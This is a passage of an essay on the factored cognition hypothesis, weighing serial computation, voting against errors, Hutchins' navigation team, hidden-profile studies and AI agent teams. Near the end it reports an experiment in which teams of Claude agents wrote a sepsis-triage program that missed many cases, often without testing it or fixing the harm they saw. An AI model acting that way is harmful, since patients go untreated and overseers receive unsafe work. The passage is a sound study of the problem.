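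In some problems, nearly every step may depend on earlier ones. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one. Both may take the same total work, but people can fill in each easy blank without solving the others, whereas each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others. They hypothesize that machine learning needs more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation, to make progress on many important problems, including mathematical reasoning and predicting how physical systems move.

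Their formal definition uses circuits made of simple logic gates. A problem counts as parallel if circuits can solve it with a number of layers that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's length, and a width that grows no faster than a power of the length itself. Such circuits have few layers even for long inputs. All other problems count as inherently serial. The standard candidate for an inherently serial problem is working out what a given circuit outputs for a given input. The obvious method goes through the gates in order, and a fast parallel method for this problem would give one for every problem that ordinary computers can solve efficiently.

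Liu and colleagues assume that no such method exists, which is widely believed but unproven. They also point out that a problem that is serial in the worst case can still have shortcuts in most practical cases, or a parallel method that gives a good enough approximation.

In some mathematics tests, language models did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among shorter ones, for the same total amount of text. This is evidence against using a crowd whose members each answer the whole question separately, but not against using a relay, in which each member continues the same chain.

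### A chain as long as the work

The factored cognition hypothesis includes no deadline, so these limits on speed don't refute it. Ought's chain of workers can be as long as the problem requires, provided each worker can take in the working state and still have time to make progress.

Liu and colleagues discuss moving particles, which are a good example of what a note has to contain. Suppose ten billiard balls are rolling around a table. Ignoring spin, a new worker can calculate where they will be a moment later from 40 numbers, which give each ball's position and velocity along the table's length and width. If her predecessor leaves only a photograph, she has the positions but not the velocities, and she must replay everything from the last complete record. The work is equally serial in both cases, so the handover fails because of what the note left out.

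A tree can also do serial work, but it loses most of its speed. Ought's tree has four levels. If every worker asks all her questions at once, at most seven turns happen in sequence, four on the way down and three on the way back up. If workers instead ask one question at a time and use each answer to write the next question, the same tree can run a million steps in sequence. At 15 minutes a turn, around the clock, this takes about 29 years.

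Language models already do something similar when they reason in writing. Most of them are transformers, which put their input through a fixed number of layers each time they produce a word or part of one. If Liu and colleagues' assumption is right, a single pass through those layers can't solve inherently serial problems in general. A model that writes out its reasoning can carry out longer serial reasoning, because each pass builds on the text produced by earlier ones. This is a relay with extremely short turns, but the context isn't short, since each pass can use all the text so far.

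Serial work is a bigger problem for Christiano's plan to train a model that replaces the tree. If the tree took a million dependent steps to reach an answer, a network of fixed depth can't, in general, give the same answer in one pass. It would have to write out its own long chain of steps. Christiano could probably accept this, since a competing AI would have to take the steps too. But training would then save much less time than you might expect from AlphaGo's instant moves.

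### Borrowing from another branch

Whatever one worker in a chain writes down can reach everyone after her, but two branches of a tree never see each other's work. Christiano's answer, in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, was to rerun the other branch inside one's own, or "just unroll the computation".

Unrolling can require far more work than letting branches communicate directly. Suppose ten branches exchange findings ten times. To work out the state of one branch after the tenth exchange, a worker needs the states of all ten after the ninth, and each of those requires all ten states after the eighth. Tracing this back to the start takes 10¹⁰ reruns. If the branches could exchange messages directly, they would need only 100 stretches of work, ten for each branch.

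The remedy Ought describes is to save every answer and look it up when the same question comes up again. That brings the number of stretches back to about 100. But if a saved answer is wrong, everyone who asks that question gets the wrong answer. Without saved answers, human workers may answer the same question differently the second time, and two branches could rely on different versions of the same result.

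A trained model is supposed to replace the tree, so Christiano cares about how many training rounds the extra depth requires. If each swap adds a level to the tree, ten swaps need about ten more rounds, and something could be lost in each round. Rerunning also doesn't help Byrnes's laser engineer, who has no reason to suspect that he needs anything from the algorithms branch.

### One mistake in a hundred

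A long chain also gives people many chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. Suppose three workers try each step independently and the group accepts the majority answer. The chance that at least two are right is

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

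and the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right rises to about 74 percent. With five workers on each step, it is about 99 percent.

Voting works better on short steps than on long ones. If each worker did all 1,000 steps alone, only about one in 23,000 would finish without a mistake, and a vote among a few of them would be useless. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) derive a general rule in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*: the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes.

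But these sums hold only if the workers make their mistakes independently, and copies of one person often won't. Suppose every copy gets the same ten of 1,000 steps wrong. Each copy is right 99 percent of the time, but voting corrects none of the errors, however many copies vote. If one copy misreads an ambiguous sentence, the others probably will too. Dai was right that copies would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees do, but employees with different backgrounds are better at catching each other's mistakes.

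Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this pattern in language models playing Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a single row by sliding and jumping. They gave the model the winning strategy and used a separate call for each move. With 11 pieces a side, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 14 percent of the time, and voting raised this to 76 percent. On longer versions, it got most moves right almost every time but got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. More votes don't help on those moves, because the most common answer is wrong.

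Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a mixed group would probably do better than a group of copies. Pushkin and Abbé tried another remedy. When votes on a move disagreed, they had the model work out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before. A mistake might then lead to a contradiction that the model could notice and correct. With 13 pieces a side, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini now succeeded in 76 percent of runs, whereas single isolated moves had stopped being reliable beyond 11. (If all the copies agree on a wrong move, though, the method never looks ahead.)

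The shortest possible turns were therefore not the best. On the harder versions, GPT-5.2 also did better when it chose how many moves to make before starting afresh than when it made one move per call without voting. Extra context can confuse a worker, but it also lets her see where a step leads.

### The two watchmakers

A person can also lose work just by having to stop, without making a mistake. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the small piece he is working on, so he prospers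 while Tempus loses his shop.

Suppose each man has a 1 percent chance of getting a call whenever he adds a part. Tempus then finishes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts, by the same calculation as for the chain of 1,000 steps. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but about nine in ten attempts at each succeed. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Counting every part they pick up, Tempus uses about 2.3 million per watch and Hora 1,170, which makes the ratio closer to 2,000.

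Ought's workers each have to stop after 15 minutes. If adding a part takes a minute, a worker can finish one of Hora's ten-part assemblies in a turn, and 111 workers could build his watch. No number of workers could build Tempus's, because it takes one person 1,000 minutes without interruption. So a long piece of reasoning can be cut into turns if it has frequent stopping points at which someone else can take over the unfinished work. Another worker can continue from a proved lemma, or from the number 81 in Rivest's puzzle, but often can't continue from a vague suspicion about why an experiment failed. The person who has the suspicion may need hours to turn it into something another worker can use.

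The parable leaves out errors. Tempus can see that his watch has fallen apart, but a worker who receives a piece with a wrong part in it may not notice, so even stable pieces need to be checked. Hora had also designed his watch to be built in groups of ten before he started work.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues combined short turns, small notes and voting in a system called MAKER, which they tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least

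2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575

moves. In earlier tests, the best language models of the time had usually managed five or six disks on their own and then failed completely.

MAKER used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, and a separate call for every vote. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. MAKER kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote has a probability p of being right and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins by a lead of k votes with probability

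pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99, a lead of three would give the whole run a 34 percent chance of success, and a lead of four would raise that to 99 percent. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer chains need little more computation per step. The model's accuracy was above 99 percent, a lead of three was enough, and MAKER made every move correctly.

Even so, the errors weren't fully independent. A few moves were much harder for the model than others, for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes on a move were also both wrong more often than would happen by chance. MAKER reduced this correlation by throwing out answers that were very long or badly formatted, which were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that such a filter would catch mistakes the model makes confidently, like those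 in Checkers Jumping.

This is strong evidence that a chain can survive a million handovers when the state is small, as it is here, where one line of text can describe the positions of all 20 disks. It is much weaker evidence that workers can divide a hard problem, because people had already divided this one. They supplied the strategy, made each move a separate task and decided what to pass from one step to the next. The usual method for an even number of disks is to alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A worker can follow this without knowing why it works, so MAKER's workers were closer to de Prony's third group than to Ought's H.

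Language models usually suggest this strategy themselves when they aren't given one. But Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one. In a preliminary experiment, they had some agents propose ways to split a problem in two and others vote on the proposals. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers. People have known for centuries how to divide up a multiplication, though, and voters can recognise a good split. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that can't be divided into such small steps, or whose division would take too much computation to find.

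## What research on groups and distributed cognition shows

MAKER's designers divided the puzzle before any of its agents made a move, but groups sometimes have to find a division themselves. One well-documented case took place on the bridge of a US Navy ship in the 1980s. Edwin Hutchins, who worked for a Navy laboratory, went aboard to study how individuals think at work. He recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that he realised only after his first period at sea how much it mattered that the crew thought together. He came to treat the navigation team as a single computing system, with abilities that nobody could predict from knowing its members individually.

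### From three landmarks to a position

When the ship, which Hutchins calls the *Palau*, enters harbour, a team of up to ten people works out its position, usually every three minutes. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes the procedure. At a signal, two sailors, one on each side of the ship, together sight three landmarks and read each one's bearing, its direction in degrees. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter then uses a kind of protractor to draw a line on the chart for each bearing, and the ship is where the lines meet.

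Nobody is aware of the whole process, and an observer only has to find a landmark and report its bearing as three digits. Two bearing lines would be enough to fix the ship's position, but they cross somewhere even when one is wrong. With three lines, a mistake makes the triangle they form larger. If an observer two nautical miles from a lighthouse reports 247 degrees instead of 237, his line misses the ship by about 650 metres.

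Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that the ship navigation teams they studied made errors at surprisingly high rates but caught virtually all of them. One reason is that sailors learn the jobs in the same order that information passes through the team, first taking bearings and later recording and plotting them. Someone who receives a wrong number has therefore usually done the job that produced it.

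In one case, a ship was directly west of its harbour at noon, and a novice had to say how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He marked the point four hours' sailing from the harbour. If the ship was already two hours out at noon, it would reach that point at 1400 and get home at 1800. To be back by 1600, it would have to turn round at 1300. A more experienced sailor could tell from the mark what the novice had been thinking.

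The observers themselves often missed errors because they treated a bearing as three digits on a scale. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing them the full circle of directions, so that an implausible number would look wrong. It therefore helps if workers understand what their numbers mean, even when the job is simple enough to do mechanically.

A tree of copies would have the crew's overlapping knowledge from the start, since every worker could do every job. But according to AcaWiki's summary of an earlier Hutchins paper, *The technology of team navigation*, crew members could also see each other's work and often helped with it, so the real division of labour was very different from the official one. Ought's workers see only what somebody sends them and can't step in uninvited.

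### A division that nobody designed

On one trip into harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass, which had let the observers read true bearings directly. Now they could measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, and someone had to do the rest:

true bearing = angle from the bow + compass heading + deviation + variation

Here the heading comes from a magnetic compass. The deviation correction accounts for the ship's magnetism, and the variation correction accounts for the difference between magnetic and true north. If the compass reads 340 degrees, the corrections are 2 and 14 degrees, and a landmark is 45 degrees to the right of the bow, these add up to 401 degrees. Subtracting a full circle of 360 degrees gives a true bearing of 41 degrees.

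Calculating three bearings separately takes nine additions. If the ship holds its course, the heading and the corrections are the same for all three, so adding those first reduces the total to five. The plotter and the recorder had to discover how to share this work while the ship was moving.

In *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (1991), Hutchins describes a rather chaotic search that ended in a stable arrangement, much like one a good designer might have chosen. Some of the changes were deliberate, but he argues that the division of labour arose without design, as each person adapted to what looked like his immediate task. He concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

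This is evidence that a group can find a good division without a planner who sees the whole problem. But it comes from one small calculation, and the crew already knew the formula. They also worked within earshot and repeated the sum many times, so they soon felt the effects of a clumsy arrangement. Ought's workers each do a task once and leave. The workers could write notes about what went wrong, but if Hutchins is right, the crew couldn't have described their solution until they had found it.

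### Facts that nobody mentions

People who can talk as much as they like still often fail to share what only they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president, each described by 16 facts. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B had four of each.

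When every student read every fact, 83 percent of the groups chose candidate A. In another version, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. Each group of four still had every fact between them and could discuss the candidates freely, but only 24 percent of these groups chose A. The discussion hadn't helped, since 25 percent of the individual students had preferred A beforehand.

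Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. It made no difference whether people talked face to face or typed.

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact known to only one member then has a 30 percent chance of coming up, but for a fact known to all four the chance is

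1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

People also form a preference before the discussion and tend to discount whatever counts against it. Hutchins found a similar danger in computer simulations of small communities of neural networks. More communication wasn't always better, because networks that influenced each other strongly from the start could all settle on the same interpretation before the evidence had much effect.

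A tree of workers might avoid the hidden-profile problem, even though its information is divided, because it doesn't need a group discussion. The person at the top could ask each of the four to write down everything she knows about the candidates. The combined list would have 48 short facts, which takes a few minutes to read, and the reader wouldn't have a favourite to defend. On this task, strict rules about who writes to whom might well work better than free discussion.

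However, the students' facts are unusually easy to combine, because a good point counts in A's favour whatever else is true. But the facts known to Wentworth's business owner and her lawyer matter only together, and either of them, if asked to list the important points, might have left out the crucial one.

### Knowing whom to ask

Asking other people for information works only if you know who has it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for a system in which people rely on each other to remember different things and know who remembers what. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991), he and two colleagues had dating couples and pairs of strangers memorise facts on various subjects without talking. The couples together remembered more than the strangers, presumably because each partner left some subjects to the other. When the experimenters told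 each person which subjects to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, because the assigned division interfered with the one they already had.

People may be able to learn who remembers what from a sheet of paper. This matters for Ought's workers, who have 15 minutes rather than the couple of months it otherwise takes. Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote found in 1995 that groups of three assembled a radio with fewer mistakes if the members had trained together rather than separately. In 2000, Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky trained people separately and then gave them written information about each other's skills. Those groups did about as well as groups that had trained together.

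That is encouraging for the hypothesis because it suggests a newcomer can read the directory that a team normally builds up through experience. But the radio builders could still talk while they worked, and each directory covered only three people. In a tree of copies, everyone has the same skills, so workers mainly need to know where earlier results are. A directory of a million results is too long for anyone to read, so workers would have to search it by asking further questions.

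### Groups that beat their best member

The hypothesis depends more on whether a group can do better than its best member than on whether it can do better than an average one, because the alternative to a tree of short steps is one capable person with plenty of time. Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, gave people a code in which the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn they could propose a sum in letters, such as A + D, and the experimenter gave the answer in letters. They then guessed what one letter stood for and learned whether they were right.

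You can learn a lot from one well-chosen sum. The ten digits add up to 45, so the ten letters that stand for them must too, and the answer, written in letters, reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5. Someone who has never thought of this can see at once that it works.

*Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (Laughlin et al., 2006) tested 760 students, working alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns to solve the problems than the best of the same number of individuals. Pairs did only about as well as the better of two individuals, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

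All the members saw every sum and could discuss it. This is closer to a tree of workers than it sounds, because the record of a whole game fits on a page, so a new worker could read it and propose the next sum. The experiment therefore supports the idea that several people can propose and check steps better than any one of them, at least when the working state is small and people can recognise a good step. It didn't test problems too big for any one member to see in full.

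In *Task Complexity Moderates Group Synergy* (2021), Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues had 1,200 participants assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and some rules limited the assignments, such as two particular students not being allowed to share. The researchers made the problem more complex by adding students, rooms and rules. On complex versions, groups of three were as fast as the fastest of three people working alone and more efficient than the most efficient of them, but on simple versions they weren't. The groups also tried a wider range of solutions, though the best individuals still found better ones.

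This gives the hypothesis some support, since you might expect a problem with more interacting rules to be harder to share. But everyone in a group worked on the same plan and could see the effect of every move. If each person had seen only one room, nobody could have noticed that moving a student out of it broke a rule somewhere else. Participants in Polymath's mathematics projects had the same advantage because they could all read the whole discussion.

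### Whether groups have a general intelligence

The research on groups and their best members is about what people gain by working together. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a 2022 review, distinguishes it from research on whether some groups are better than others at almost everything. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this in a general factor of intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010).

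*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that, in two studies with 192 small groups, a single factor accounted for 43 to 44 percent of the variation in performance across tasks. The factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for computer draughts and 0.28 for an architectural design. Its correlation with members' average intelligence was only 0.15. Groups scored higher if their members took turns speaking more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

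Critics doubt both the factor and the measures. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8 percent of the differences between groups. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined the results for 857 groups and found an average correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on further tasks. More than half of those groups came from studies that hadn't controlled for the members' own intelligence. *High-performing teams* cites studies by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta in which members' average intelligence explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Another problem is that many people score close to the maximum on the eye-reading test.

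In another, more favourable 2021 analysis, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and found that how a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' skill did.

The argument matters a good deal to anyone choosing a team, but not much to the factored cognition hypothesis. These studies compare groups with other groups, not with one person who has more time, and the members worked on the same material and talked freely. Findings about equal turns in conversation have little relevance when the workers don't talk to each other. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports a more relevant result. Some of its groups communicated only by text, and a single factor still explained 41 percent of the variation in their scores, compared with 49 percent for groups that met in person. So some groups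 can be consistently better than others even when they communicate only by text, but this doesn't show that text-only groups did as well as groups that met in person.

### Teams of AI agents

Experimenters can control what AI agents see and whom they can message far more strictly than they can with people. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent. The table gives the change in success rate, relative to one agent, for four of the tasks.

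| Who can exchange messages | Financial analysis | Office tasks | Fixing software | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | +57% | −11% | −14.9% | −70.0% |
| Each agent and a coordinator | +80.8% | −1.2% | −3.1% | −50.3% |
| Every pair of agents | +74.5% | +5.6% | −5.4% | −41.5% |
| A coordinator and some pairs | +73.1% | −1.2% | −2.1% | −39.1% |

The financial questions are easy to divide. One agent can read the news about regulation, another the company's filings and a third the reports on its operations, and the coordinator needs only their conclusions. With a coordinator, the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

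The Minecraft tasks are short sequences of steps. A single agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in the right places and crafting the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although any one agent could see both at once. The agents' messages about this used the same budget as their thinking.

The design with a coordinator is the closest to Ought's tree, though it has only two levels. It did best on the financial questions, where letting agents talk to each other added nothing. On the planning tasks, every extra communication channel reduced the loss in performance. This is roughly what we would expect from Simon's idea of near-decomposability, because agents need to talk more when their tasks affect each other more.

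The planning result is good evidence that dividing a short sequential job wastes effort, but weak evidence that a tree of workers with plenty of effort to spare couldn't do it. The teams shared one agent's budget, so each member had less room to think, whereas each new worker in Ought's thought experiment brings another 15 minutes. Adding agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, which suggests that better models will gain less from teams on tasks they can already do, though they may gain on harder ones.

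None of these teams had more than nine agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. Such figures depend on how the agents communicate, and nobody knows whether they would hold for a deep tree in which each worker deals only with her own questions.

### Problems that fall between the parts

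Agents that share a goal can still leave a serious fault unfixed because it is outside their part of the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that selects which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

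No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other. In some runs, one agent did everything. In others, a manager divided the program into eight modules and assigned each to a coder with its own context. The coders couldn't message each other, but they could all read the shared files.

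With the strongest model, Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at three points. So a more capable model doesn't reliably make a team safer.

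The teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, notice the harm, or fix it if they did notice. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to four, though the same behaviours explained much less on the recommender. The researchers call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the victim fell silent, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. The students in this second group couldn't talk to the other listeners, so they couldn't find out whether anyone had already gone for help.

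Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably solved the problem. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

This experiment measured which goal a team sacrificed, not whether it could solve a hard problem, but it bears closely on the hypothesis because the agents worked in separate contexts and communicated mostly through a manager. It also shows an important gap in Ought's assumption of well-motivated workers. The coders were all willing to help, and each could do its own part properly while the program as a whole discharged patients with sepsis.

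A tree could deal with this particular fault fairly easily, because one worker could run the program on the 400 training records and count the cases it missed, which takes very little context. But someone would have to ask for this check, and the agents in these teams often didn't, even though the task description gave them the target. Having a safety lead helped partly because it gave one agent a view of the whole system, which is possible for a small program but not for something too big for any one worker to understand.

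### Which groups resemble the tree

Unlike Ought's workers, the groups in Laughlin's, Almaatouq's and the collective intelligence studies shared nearly all of the context and talked as they worked, so their success doesn't show that workers could manage without either. Hidden profile experiments are more relevant because they limit what each person knows, although not what she can say. They show that a group can have all the facts it needs among its members and still choose wrongly, and they suggest that written questions might work better than a discussion.

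The AI teams come closest to the conditions in the hypothesis, since experimenters limited both context and communication. They did well on questions with separable parts and badly on short sequential tasks, as both sides of the argument would expect. Each agent could still take in far more than a person can read in 15 minutes, and the biggest team in these studies, which wrote consulting proposals, had 12 members. The *Palau*'s crew is the best example here of people working out how to divide a task as they went along, but they could do it partly because they stayed on the bridge and heard what happened to their numbers.
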